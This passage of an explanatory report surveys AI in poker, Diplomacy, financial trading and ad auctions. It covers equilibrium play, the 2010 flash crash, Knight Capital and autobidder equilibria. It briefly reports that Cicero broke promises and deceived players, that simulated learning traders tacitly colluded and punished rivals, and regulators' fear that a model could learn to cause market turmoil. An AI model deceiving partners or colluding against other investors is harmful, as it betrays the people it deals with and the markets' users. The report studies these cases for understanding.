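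The evidence for Libratus is stronger than that for Pluribus. Even after a statistical correction for luck, Pluribus's winning rate against five professionals had a standard error of 2.5, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about zero to almost 10. But Pluribus never adapted to the professionals, and its results still stayed fairly steady over the 12 days, which suggests that they didn't find a weakness to exploit. Brown and Sandholm note that people did learn to beat the programs that had won at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2, perhaps because the training methods for those programs didn't guarantee an equilibrium.

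Pluribus had no such guarantee either, because the game had six players. The researchers who built Cicero suggest that self-play may still have been enough because poker gives players few chances to cooperate.

### Diplomacy and Cicero

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Each turn, they negotiate in private pairs, then all submit their orders at once. One player's army can support another's attack, so almost everyone needs allies, but promises are not binding.

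A program that trains only against itself can develop conventions that people don't share. Drivers who learned only from each other might all settle on the left side of the road. They wouldn't crash into each other, so more practice together would only confirm the habit, but it would be disastrous in a country that drives on the right. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, found the same problem even when players couldn't send messages. A self-play program that was superhuman at two-player versions of the game did poorly in games with several people. In earlier research, programs allowed to develop their own negotiating language completed their tasks in language that people couldn't understand.

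Meta's Cicero therefore learned from people as well as from self-play. Meta trained its language model on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games. A separate planning program predicted what each player would do, chose Cicero's moves and gave the language model the moves to write about. If the plan was to attack Bulgaria with Italy's support, for example, the language model would write a message asking Italy for that support.

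The planner stayed close to human play by trading off two goals, a high score and resemblance to what people do. If τ(*a*) is the probability that a person would choose action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) is the score that the planner expects from it, the planner gives the action a weight of

τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ).

λ sets how much weight the planner gives to human habits. Suppose people defend 80 per cent of the time and attack 20 per cent, and the expected score is 0.3 for defending and 0.5 for attacking. With λ = 1, the planner predicts an attack 23 per cent of the time, close to the human rate. With λ = 0.1, the figure rises to 65 per cent. Cicero repeated such calculations for all players until their predicted strategies were consistent with one another. It used a much smaller λ for its own moves than for its predictions of other people's, so it could depart from human habits when following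 them would lower its expected score.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes for negotiation in each turn. Its 82 opponents didn't know that they were playing against a machine. It averaged 25.8 per cent of the points in a game, compared with 12.4 per cent for its human opponents, and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than one game. It came second among the 19 participants who had played at least five. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that longer negotiations would be a harder test, because people then make more detailed plans and might notice Cicero's occasional contradictions.

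The researchers called Cicero largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in a 2024 survey of deception by AI systems. They described a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on a move against England and then promised England help with its defence.

Some of Cicero's broken promises follow from its design. Its messages had to fit the moves it was planning for the current turn, but it made a new plan every time it sent or received a message. A promise could therefore match the plan when Cicero sent it and contradict the plan a few minutes later. When Cicero wrote about later turns, it took the moves from a model that imitated human players, who often betray each other. A filter also blocked messages that would lower Cicero's expected score, such as one that gave away an attack. None of this fully explains Park and colleagues'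 example, where the plan against England came before the reassurance.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirms that Cicero wins most of its games but finds that it hasn't mastered persuasion. Mastering it would require a program to keep its words consistent with its actions and use messages to build and manage alliances. Cicero's success may therefore owe more to its moves than to its negotiating.

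### What changed for poker players

Serious players now study with solvers, programs that calculate near-equilibrium play for a chosen situation. A player can enter a hand from last night's game and see how often to bluff with each holding. Players could also learn from how Pluribus played. Its play matched the usual advice not to enter a hand by merely matching the big blind, except from the seat that has already paid half of it. But it often opened a betting round with a bet after ending the previous one with a call, which most professionals considered a mistake. Elias told Carnegie Mellon University that its main strength was mixing its actions truly at random, which most people can't do consistently.

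Cheats can use the same technology. Pluribus ran on two processors and took about 20 seconds a hand when playing against copies of itself, roughly twice as fast as professionals usually play. Brown and Sandholm didn't release its code because people play poker for money. Online poker sites commonly ban bots and forbid players to consult solvers during a hand, but allow them to study with solvers between games. A site can look for accounts that play without rest or always act after the same delay. It is harder to catch a person who reads a solver's advice on a second screen and clicks the buttons himself. Although he is only taking advice and a bot's owner has delegated the decision, opponents face much the same strategy in both cases.

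Poker programs also kept improving after 2019. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) lets researchers test their own programs against GTO Wizard AI, an agent that approximates equilibrium play. The agent can play against one opponent or several, but the benchmark's first release covers only two-player no-limit hold'em. In that game, the agent beat Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 computer poker championship, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands.

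### Language models at the poker table

General LLMs play worse than these specialised programs. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples of good play and then by trial and error. Its explanations sounded more like a professional's, but its play fell short of the equilibrium. It played much better when the researchers let it call a solver, a tool that human players also use to study.

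In 2025 the website PokerBattle.ai ran a contest between nine LLMs, which started with $100,000 each and played for several days. OpenAI's o3 won $36,691, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won $33,641 and Grok won $28,796, while Meta's Llama 4 lost everything, according to results quoted in SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results*. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that most of the models struggled with bluffing, the order of play and basic arithmetic.

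The order of the top three means little. Each model played 3,799 hands with a big blind of $20. If results vary by about ten big blinds a hand, which is typical of no-limit poker, luck alone gives each total a standard error of about $12,000, much larger than the $3,050 gap between first and second.

In *LLM Poker Arena* (January 2026), Ohanian had six LLMs play 15,000 two-player hands against each other. GPT-5.2 came first, winning 143 big blinds per 100 hands, almost ten times Libratus's rate against professionals. But a player who folds every hand loses only about 75 per 100, so GPT-5.2's opponents would have lost less, on average, by always folding. The ranking doesn't show how any of the LLMs would do against a good human player.

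Some newer tests are larger. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* put 17 models through 20,000 hands at a ten-seat table, and *Poker Arena* ran seven models through 50 sessions of 1,000 hands. *Poker Arena* also scores separate skills, such as choosing bet sizes, because a total score alone may not show why a model wins or loses.

### What the games leave out

Brown and Sandholm expected Libratus's methods to spread to other situations with hidden information, and Sandholm founded two companies that license such methods for business, medicine and defence. But poker is easier for a program than a business negotiation, partly because its rules are fixed and Libratus could list every legal move. In a negotiation, a supplier who dislikes an offer can bring in a new partner, change the product or go to court.

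Poker also has known payoffs. Both sides want chips, and a program can count them. A negotiator may not know whether the other side cares most about price, speed or saving face, and may be unsure how to rank her own side's goals. CFR needs a numerical payoff for each outcome, because without one it can't calculate what a different choice would have earned.

Machines can also practise these games with almost nothing at stake. Pluribus trained for eight days by replaying simulated hands with different bets and comparing the results, without losing any money. Cicero needed records of people playing, but it had tens of thousands of games to learn from, all under the same rules. A company negotiating a merger, by contrast, can't go back and try a lower offer.

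## Trading in financial markets

Trading gives a machine far more feedback than a merger negotiation does, because every trade ends in a profit or a loss and a busy market produces thousands of results a day. Programs were therefore making trading decisions long before LLMs existed. Most of those decisions take less than a second, and people still make most of the slower ones.

### What machines decide and what people decide

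Suppose a pension fund's managers decide to sell £50 million of shares in a supermarket chain. A program splits the order into thousands of small ones and decides when, where and at what price to offer each. Many of the buyers are programs too. Some belong to market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell all day and earn the spread, which is the gap between their two prices. Each firm is at step 3, because people set the program's limits and can switch it off. But for seconds at a time the market is close to step 4, with programs deciding for both buyers and sellers.

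Three kinds of program do this work, and most of the historical evidence concerns the oldest.

| Kind of program | How it chooses | What people usually decide |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written fast-trading rules | Follows conditions that programmers wrote, such as "if the index rises, buy this share" | The rules, the limits and when to stop |
| Learned trading models | Finds patterns in past data, or learns by trial and error which orders pay | The goal, the training data and the limits |
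| LLM agents | Read news and figures, then suggest a trade or place it | Nearly always, whether to trade |

Tsvetkova and colleagues date fast automated trading to the mid-1990s and write that it now dominates share, futures and currency markets worldwide. Machine-learned models came later. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, cite a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, to adjust how long an order must wait before it can trade. This is a narrow decision, made within limits that Nasdaq sets.

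The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes large asset managers and trading firms that use machine learning models to forecast price swings, build portfolios and judge the tone of company announcements. The board found little evidence so far of anyone using generative AI, which includes LLMs, for fully autonomous trading. Some banks give their traders AI assistants that compare ways of hedging a risk and advise on them. Firms are also exploring agents that scan the news, generate a trading signal and prepare the order.

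### The race to react first

If a market maker offers to sell a share at £10.00 and public news then raises its value to £10.02, the market maker will try to cancel the offer, and other firms will try to buy before it does. None of them has private information. If the market maker and nine rivals are equally fast, the market maker will cancel in time in about one race in ten. It recovers its losses from the other nine by charging a wider spread to everyone, including pension funds.

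Ordinary exchange records don't show these races because they leave out orders that arrived too late. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) instead uses the messages that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange, which include failed attempts to buy or cancel. The data contained 2.2 billion messages about shares in the FTSE 350 index from 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

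Each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted five to ten millionths of a second. They made up about 20 per cent of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses. A typical race was worth only about half of the smallest step by which the price could move. But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races together cost investors about 0.005 per cent of the value they trade, or 50p on £10,000. Across the world's stock markets, that would be around $5 billion a year. The worldwide figure is rougher than the London ones because it extrapolates from nine weeks of data on one exchange to markets with different rules.

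An exchange could end most of the races by collecting orders for, say, a tenth of a second and matching them all at one price. A head start of a few millionths of a second would then seldom matter, and firms would have to compete by offering a better price. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would lower the cost of trading by 17 per cent.

Defenders of fast trading reply that automation had already lowered that cost by much more. In a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in April 2010, the fund manager Vanguard estimated that the cost had fallen by about half of one per cent per trade over the previous 10 to 15 years, or £50 on £10,000. As a customer of fast traders, Vanguard had no obvious reason to flatter them. But American exchanges also cut the smallest price step from a sixteenth of a dollar to one cent in 2001, which would have narrowed spreads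 without any new software. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld separated the effect of automation from that of the smaller price step in a 2011 paper on the New York Stock Exchange, which had introduced automatic price updates for a few shares at a time in 2003. They found that spreads narrowed as automated trading grew, chiefly for large companies.

Both sides can be right, because machines made trading much cheaper than it was by hand, but it would be cheaper still without the race for speed.

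### The crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices had already fallen that day because of worries about Greek government debt. In the early afternoon they dropped another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, published a joint account of the episode in September 2010. It centres on the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

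1. At 2.32 p.m. a fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in its shares. Its program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. Fast-trading firms bought many of the contracts. These firms hold little for long, so between 2.41 and 2.44 they sold about 2,000 of them again, and the price fell by roughly 3 per cent.
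3. The firms also traded rapidly with one another, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Under its rule, 10,000 contracts changing hands in a minute meant selling 900 in the next, and 50,000 meant selling 4,500, even if no new buyer had appeared. In one stretch of 14 seconds, fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.
4. Buyers withdrew. By 2.45 the outstanding offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of that morning's level.
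5. At 2.45 and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.
6. Many firms' systems had meanwhile stopped trading individual shares because prices were moving too far. The only offers left for some shares were placeholders that nobody had expected to use, and trades went through at one cent or at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

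The fund's program worked as designed, following a rule that would have been harmless on a quiet day. The fast traders were also following their own rules. The year before, the same fund company had taken more than five hours to sell a similar amount, using a mix of manual and automated trading that took account of price and time.

Researchers and officials still disagree about the cause. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, objected that the order made up less than 9 per cent of trading volume while it was being carried out, and that more than half of it was sold as the market recovered. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in 2017 that fast traders did not change their behaviour when prices fell. Tsvetkova and colleagues likewise conclude that fast-trading programs amplified the crash but did not cause it.

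In 2015 American prosecutors blamed the flash crash of May 2010 partly on Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. He had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, to make other traders expect a fall. He pleaded guilty in 2016. But Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, who reconstructed the trading in 2017, thought it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash. They and the regulators had a record of every order, but they could not rerun the afternoon without Sarao's orders, or without a mutual fund's large sell order that day, to see whether prices would still have crashed.

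### Knight Capital

The 2010 crash came from the way several firms' programs reacted to one another. Knight Capital, an American market maker, ruined itself on 1 August 2012 without any such interaction. The SEC's October 2013 order against the firm explains how.

Knight had written code for a new New York Stock Exchange scheme that handled small investors' orders. A technician mistakenly copied it to only seven of the firm's eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an older function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When orders for the new scheme arrived, the eighth server ran Power Peg instead. Power Peg was supposed to send out small orders until it had filled a customer's large one. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part of the program that counted the shares already bought, so Power Peg kept sending orders after the large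 one had been filled.

Knight's staff at first made things worse by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which then started running Power Peg too. In 45 minutes Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of others, and getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. A rival, Getco, took over the firm the next year.

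A human trader would probably have noticed the mistake before buying the wrong share a thousand times. Delegating trading to a program made the mistake expensive because the program repeated it faster than anyone could find the cause, and Knight had no limit that would cut the program off from the market.

### How similar programs sell together

Suppose ten funds each hold £100 million of the same share. Each fund has a program that sells a fifth of its holding once the price has fallen by a set amount, and each such sale pushes the price down by another half per cent. If the first program sells after a fall of 2 per cent, the second after 3 per cent and so on, a fall of 2 per cent makes only one fund sell. That sale takes the total fall to 2.5 per cent, which is too small to trigger the second program, so the selling stops. But if all ten programs sell after a fall of 2 per cent, with nothing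 else changed, the price ends up 7 per cent down.

Something like this happened in August 2007 to hedge funds that picked shares by statistical methods. Khandani and Lo rebuilt a simple version of such a strategy and found it would have lost nearly 7 per cent over three days, then regained almost 6 per cent on the fourth, while there was little sign of trouble in the wider market. They thought one large fund had probably sold its portfolio quickly. The other funds held many of the same shares, so they lost money and had to sell as well.

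According to Tsvetkova and colleagues, the trades of fast-trading programs are also more closely correlated than those of human traders, because most of the programs react similarly to the same public information. Learned models could make firms more alike without their knowing it, if the firms train them on the same data or build on the same few models from outside suppliers. Two fund managers can compare their hand-written selling rules, but they can't easily compare what two large neural networks will do in a crash unlike any in their training data.

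A trading halt interrupts this loop by stopping one program's sales from triggering the next. It also gives people time to find out whether there is real news, and buyers time to arrive. After the 2010 crash, American exchanges began to pause trading in a share if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. In 2013 they started to replace this rule with a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes, set at 5 per cent either way for most large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The whole market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, which happened four times in March 2020.

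Halts can also cause selling, because traders anticipate them and plan around them. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused its stock markets after a 5 per cent fall and closed them for the day after 7 per cent. Investors who feared being unable to sell later had a reason to sell early. The markets closed early on two of the first four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and the regulator withdrew the rule.

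### Learned traders that hold back

A trading program with hand-written rules follows them, even when the result surprises everyone, but one that learns can also arrive at a strategy its owner never thought of. Dou and colleagues studied this by simulating a market with two traders who know what an asset is worth. The other participants are a market maker, investors who don't revise their estimate of the asset's worth when its price changes, and "noise traders" who buy and sell at random.

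Informed traders have a reason to limit their buying, because it raises the price. Suppose an asset is worth £106, everyone else expects it to be worth £100, and each unit the informed traders buy raises the price by 1p. The table shows their profits in pounds, with the first trader's profit listed first.

| | Other buys 150 | Other buys 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Trader buys 150 | 450, 450 | 375, 500 |
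| Trader buys 200 | 500, 375 | 400, 400 |

In a single round, both informed traders buy 200, which is the Nash equilibrium, and the price reaches £104. If both buy only 150, each earns £50 more and the price stops at £103. Other investors then sell to them too cheaply, and the price reflects the asset's value less accurately.

Dou and colleagues gave both traders Q-learning, one of the simplest kinds of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a score for every order size in every situation, here defined by the last price and the asset's last and current values. After each round it updates the score of the order that it placed:

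new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + ρ × best score in the next situation).

α sets how fast the program forgets, and ρ how much it values later profits; the researchers used 0.01 and 0.95. Early on, the program often picks orders at random, and later it nearly always picks the one with the highest score. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. Yet across 1,000 runs of each experiment they kept supracompetitive profits, in one of two ways.

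When there was little random trading and plenty of investors with fixed estimates, the programs learned to punish. Dou and colleagues tested this by disturbing the price after training. The programs did not react to a small disturbance, but after a larger one both traded aggressively in the next round and a little in the one after, then held back again. This is close to the tacit collusion that researchers have found in simulated shop prices, except that each program responds to the market price instead of its rival's price. The programs' profits were about 10 per cent higher than under competition, which was about three quarters of the way to the most they could have earned together. When the researchers hid the last price from the programs, the extra profit disappeared.

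With a lot of random trading, the programs didn't punish at all, but became cautious after unlucky losses. Suppose that buying 200 units has a score of 8,000, which is right for a steady profit of £400 a round. In one round noise traders happen to buy 300 units, the price rises to £107 and the program loses £200. The score falls to 0.99 × 8,000 + 0.01 × (−200 + 0.95 × 8,000) = 7,994. If a smaller order has a score of 7,996, the program switches to it and rarely tries 200 again, so the score that is too low is never corrected. A score that is too high does get corrected, because the program keeps choosing that order until its results average out. The same noise reduces profit by £600 on an order of 200 but by only £450 on an order of 150, so the program is more likely to drop large orders this way. Both programs end up trading cautiously and earn more as a result. Dou and colleagues call this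 collusion through "artificial stupidity". It also appeared whenever few investors had fixed estimates, however little random trading there was.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement when, according to the paper itself, there was no agreement, communication or intent. The objection to the first mechanism is mostly about vocabulary, since punishing a rival for competing has the same effect on other investors whether or not anyone agreed to it. The objection to the second is stronger, because two programs that trade timidly without reacting to each other are not colluding, even tacitly. A regulator who looked for signs of punishment would find none.

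The simulations don't show that this happens in real markets, and Dou and colleagues present them as a proof of concept. Both traders ran the same program with the same settings, and the programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle down. At one decision a second, 20 million rounds would take more than three years of American trading days. A firm could train its program in a simulator, but only against simulated rivals. Firms might also buy better software to undercut timid competitors. Dou and colleagues tested a version of this by letting the programs choose how fast they forget. The programs tended to settle on cruder learning, even though either could have gained by upgrading alone.

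### Language models trading real money

Past prices are a poor test of an LLM, because its training data may include what happened next. Live trading avoids this problem. In October 2025, for its Alpha Arena contest, the start-up Nof1 gave six LLMs $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures for about 17 days. According to its published results, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22 per cent and DeepSeek's model about 5 per cent. The other four lost money: Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 31 per cent, Grok 4 about 45 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro about 57 per cent and GPT-5 about 63 per cent. In a two-week second round with American shares, an unreleased Grok model came first with an average gain of about 12 per cent.

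These returns are weak evidence of skill. Bitcoin's price typically moves by about 2.5 per cent in a day. The contestants could borrow, and a position worth five times a trader's own money would gain or lose about 12.5 per cent of that money a day. Over 17 days, that gives a standard deviation of roughly 12.5 × √17, or 52 per cent. Luck alone could therefore account for a gain of 22 per cent, and for most of the gap between first and last. The best of six equally unskilled traders will also usually have a good return.

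A longer contest would help, but only slowly. Suppose an excellent trader's average yearly gain, above what a safe investment pays, is as large as the typical yearly swing in its returns. After *T* years, its average gain will be √*T* times the standard error. That is 0.2 standard errors after 17 days, and it takes four years to reach two, a common threshold for ruling out luck. In that time, the developer will have replaced the model several times.

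In Alpha Arena, LLMs ran trading accounts for weeks without a person approving each order, and some lost more than half their money. Each had only $10,000, too little to move the market, so the contest doesn't show what would happen if many investors handed their savings to the same model.

### What financial authorities have seen and what they fear

The damage that regulators have documented in detail occurred in 2010 and 2012 and came from hand-written rules. Nearly all their statements about learned models and LLMs are warnings. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models might take similar positions and then sell together in a crisis. It also said that a model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it. Dou and colleagues' programs learned to exploit other investors without being told to, which makes this second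 risk more plausible, but the committee did not say it had happened.

Authorities might also miss the early signs. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) drew on a survey with 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most collected data on how firms use AI, but few collected any on whether it makes firms' trades more alike, and the FSB said monitoring was still at an early stage. The lack of recorded harm from machine-learning trading programs is therefore weak evidence that they have caused none.

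In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board again listed correlated markets among the main dangers of AI, alongside dependence on a few suppliers, cyber attacks and poorly understood models. It proposed 12 non-binding practices for financial firms, including human oversight that matches the risk and autonomy of each system, and has since finalised them. Most concern how a firm runs its own AI, and firms that follow all of them can still own the same shares and sell them at the same time.

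Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors on 31 August 2026. He described the financial system as resilient so far, but named the most advanced AI models as a risk, along with economic weakness and growing leverage, or borrowing to invest. Leverage makes any shared mistake more dangerous. A fund with £100 of its own money and £400 of loans holds £500 of shares. If the shares fall by 10 per cent, it has £450 of shares and £50 of its own money left, and must sell £200 of shares to return to its original ratio. Its selling lowers the price for every other fund that holds the shares, whether a person or a program made the first sale.

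## Auctions for online advertising

When someone opens a web page or types a search, an auction lasting a fraction of a second often decides which advertisement appears. A large advertiser may enter thousands of these auctions a day. Advertisers used to set a bid in advance for each group of search terms. Many now state only a goal, such as a daily budget and the most they will pay on average for a sale, and a program called an autobidder chooses a bid for each auction. Online advertising is close to step 4 all day, with machines deciding on all sides, while share trading comes close to it for seconds at a time.

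Few figures show what share of spending goes through automated bidding. Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids* claims that more than 80 per cent of the company's advertisers use it, but that figure gives small and large advertisers equal weight. According to Search Engine Land, Performance Max, a type of campaign that leaves the bidding to Google's software, accounted for 62 per cent of spending on Google's shopping advertisements in the last quarter of 2025. Other shopping campaigns can also use automated bidding, so the automated share was probably higher.

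Software has also begun to manage budgets. Google's *New AI-powered bidding and budgeting innovations in Search and Shopping* describes a feature that spreads a fixed sum over several days or weeks, and reports that advertisers using it made 66 per cent fewer budget changes by hand.

### How an autobidder chooses its bids

Suppose a hotel wants as many bookings as possible at an average cost of no more than £50. If the software predicts that an advertisement has a 2 per cent chance of producing a booking, the slot is worth 0.02 × £50 = £1. The autobidder then tries to win as much value as possible without paying more in total than the slots it wins are worth.

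Many of the auctions in this research are second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the hotel can bid for three slots worth £1 each, and the highest rival bids are 40p, 90p and £1.60. The autobidder buys all three, because their total price of £2.90 is less than their total value of £3. A bidder maximising profit would refuse the third slot, which costs 60p more than it is worth.

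The autobidder can set all of these bids with one number. In a second-price auction, a bid determines whether the hotel wins a slot but not what it pays, so the autobidder only has to choose which slots to buy. It should buy the cheapest ones relative to their value, up to some cut-off. If it bids 1.7 times each slot's value, it wins exactly those slots that cost less than 1.7 times their value.

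Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019), in *Autobidding with Constraints*, derive the best multiplier. For a target like the hotel's, it is 1 + 1/α, where α is the extra value the autobidder could win by exceeding its limit by £1. If the next slots cost £1.60 per £1 of value, each £1 of value uses up 60p of that allowance. The full £1 is therefore enough to win £1.67 of value, and the multiplier is 1 + 1/1.67 = 1.6. They also prove that this kind of formula is optimal only in truthful auctions, where a bidder who wants profit does best by bidding exactly what a slot is worth.

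Future prices are unknown, so the autobidder has to adjust the multiplier as it goes. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by Google researchers, describes a simple method for an advertiser with a budget and no target. An advertiser with £1,000 for 10,000 auctions can spend an average of 10p on each. The program bids the slot's value divided by 1 + β, starting with β = 0. After each auction it raises β by 0.01 for every penny spent above 10p, or lowers it by 0.01 for every penny below. If it wins a slot worth 60p for 30p, β rises to 0.2 and its next bid for such a slot is 50p. If it then loses and pays nothing, β falls to 0.1 and the bid rises to about 55p. When prices and values come from a stable distribution, the total shortfall from the best possible result grows only with the square root of the number of auctions, so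 the average shortfall per auction shrinks towards zero.

### When every advertiser has one

An autobidder can do well for its own advertiser and still leave advertisers as a group with less value than they could have had. Suppose a hotel and a florist compete for two slots, one on a travel page and one on a wedding page, and neither advertiser may pay more in total than the slots it wins are worth to it.

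| | Travel page | Wedding page |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the hotel | £1 | £0.10 |
| Worth to the florist | £0 | £1 |
| Hotel's bid (11 × value) | £11 | £1.10 |
| Florist's bid (1 × value) | £0 | £1 |
| Result | Hotel wins, pays £0 | Hotel wins, pays £1 |

The hotel pays £1 for slots worth £1.10 to it in total, so it stays within its limit. It uses the free travel slot to subsidise a wedding slot that is worth ten times as much to the florist. The florist can't win the wedding slot back, because it would have to pay £1.10 for a slot it values at £1. This Nash equilibrium produces £1.10 of value, while the best allocation would produce £2.

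If the wedding slot were worth only 1p to the hotel, a multiplier of 101 would have the same effect and the total would be £1.01, barely more than half of the best. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta prove that the total is at least half of the best possible at any equilibrium, however many advertisers there are. In a simple case with targets and no budgets, they argue that when a slot goes to the wrong advertiser, the one who should have won it bid at least its full value, so the winner paid at least that much. The value lost on these slots is therefore no more than what advertisers paid in total, which is no more than the value they won. The best possible total is at most the value won plus the value lost, and so at most twice the value won.

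One half is a worst case, and the same two advertisers can also reach a good equilibrium. If both multiply their values by 5, the florist bids £5 for the wedding slot and pays 50p. The hotel can't afford to outbid it, and the total is £2. Which equilibrium they reach may depend on where the multipliers start. The 2024 survey by Aggarwal and colleagues cites a study by Paes Leme and others in which two autobidders had two stable outcomes, and three autobidders could cycle forever. Other research in the survey shows that some common bidding methods secure at least half of the best total even when they never settle.

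### Auction rules for machine bidders

Auction designers traditionally assume that only bidders know what an item is worth to them. But an advertising platform often predicts this value itself. *Truthful Auctions for Automated Bidding in Online Advertising* (2023) even assumes that the platform can calculate each slot's value to each advertiser exactly.

Deng and Mao (2021), in *Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World*, use this knowledge to improve the result. The platform adds a boost to each bid in proportion to the slot's value to that advertiser. If the boost equals the value, the florist's £1 bid for the wedding slot counts as £2, while the hotel gets a boost of only 10p. The hotel would have to pay £1.90 to win, more than both slots are worth to it, so it gives up. Researchers have also tried giving the slot to the second-highest bidder some of the time when the top bids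 are close, a line of work that *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) traces to Mehta. The 2024 survey gives these guarantees:

| Auction | Guaranteed share of the best total | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 50% | None on the number of bidders |
| Second-price type, partly random | about 53% | Two bidders |
| First-price, partly random | about 56% | Two bidders |
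| Second-price with boosts equal to value | 67% | Platform knows the values |
| First-price | 100% | One multiplier per advertiser, no budgets |

In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid. With a single multiplier, the hotel would have to pay £11 for the travel slot if it raised its wedding bid to £1.10. But the guarantee falls back to 50 per cent if the autobidder can choose each bid separately, because the hotel could then bid almost nothing for the travel slot and just over £1 for the wedding slot.

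We can infer little from these figures about how auctions perform on ordinary days. The survey describes simulations with artificial data in which first-price auctions produced more value and more profit than second-price ones, even when autobidders could use different multipliers for different groups of searches.

### Programs that learn to bid low

Google moved its advertising exchange from second-price to first-price auctions in 2019. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) tested how learning programs behave under each rule. Two programs competed repeatedly for an item worth 1 to each of them, and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. They used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that Dou and colleagues gave their simulated traders, but kept only one score per bid and had no record of earlier auctions. Each experiment consisted of 1,000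 runs of a million auctions.

In a single second-price auction, the only equilibrium is for both programs to bid 0.95. In a single first-price auction, both bidding 0.90 is also an equilibrium, because a program that raised its bid to 0.95 would win twice as often but make half the profit per win, so its expected profit would not rise. The programs in second-price auctions ended up bidding 0.95, and the seller earned 0.95 per auction. In first-price auctions, the seller earned 0.24 on average.

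Suppose two programs are both bidding 0.30 in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. One tries 0.35, wins every time and earns 0.65. The other keeps losing, tries other bids and also reaches 0.35, after which each earns 0.325 on average. The programs update only the score of the bid they place, so the score for 0.30 still reflects the 0.35 it earned earlier. Both go back to 0.30, and the cycle starts again.

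In a second-price auction, a program that outbids a rival at 0.30 pays 0.30 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95. It has no reason to bid only slightly more than its rival, so the two programs are less likely to return to the same low bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations. When they started both programs at 0.40, the first-price bids stayed low while the second-price bids climbed back to 0.95. Limiting the programs to small experiments also made little difference.

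Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won restored competition. A program could then update the score of every bid after each auction. If its rival bid 0.35, for example, the program could calculate that 0.30 would have earned nothing and lower the score for 0.30, making it less likely to return to that bid. Bids rose to about 0.90, the lower of the two equilibria. Google began giving buyers this information when it changed its auctions in 2019. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that disclosure could backfire with programs that remember past bids, because these could use the information to detect and punish a rival that raises its bid.

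Later experiments suggest that the gap between the two auction types is less general. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) found that the low bids depend on the scores the programs start with. Banchio and Skrzypacz set those scores higher than any bid could earn, which makes a program try every option early. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) found almost no difference between the auction types with plain Q-learning, but second-price auctions earned more when the programs also used information about each auction. First-price auctions earned more when bidders spread a budget over many auctions. Those bidders most resemble the autobidders that advertisers use, so the fall to 0.24 is a poor forecast for real advertising auctions.

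### People choose the goals

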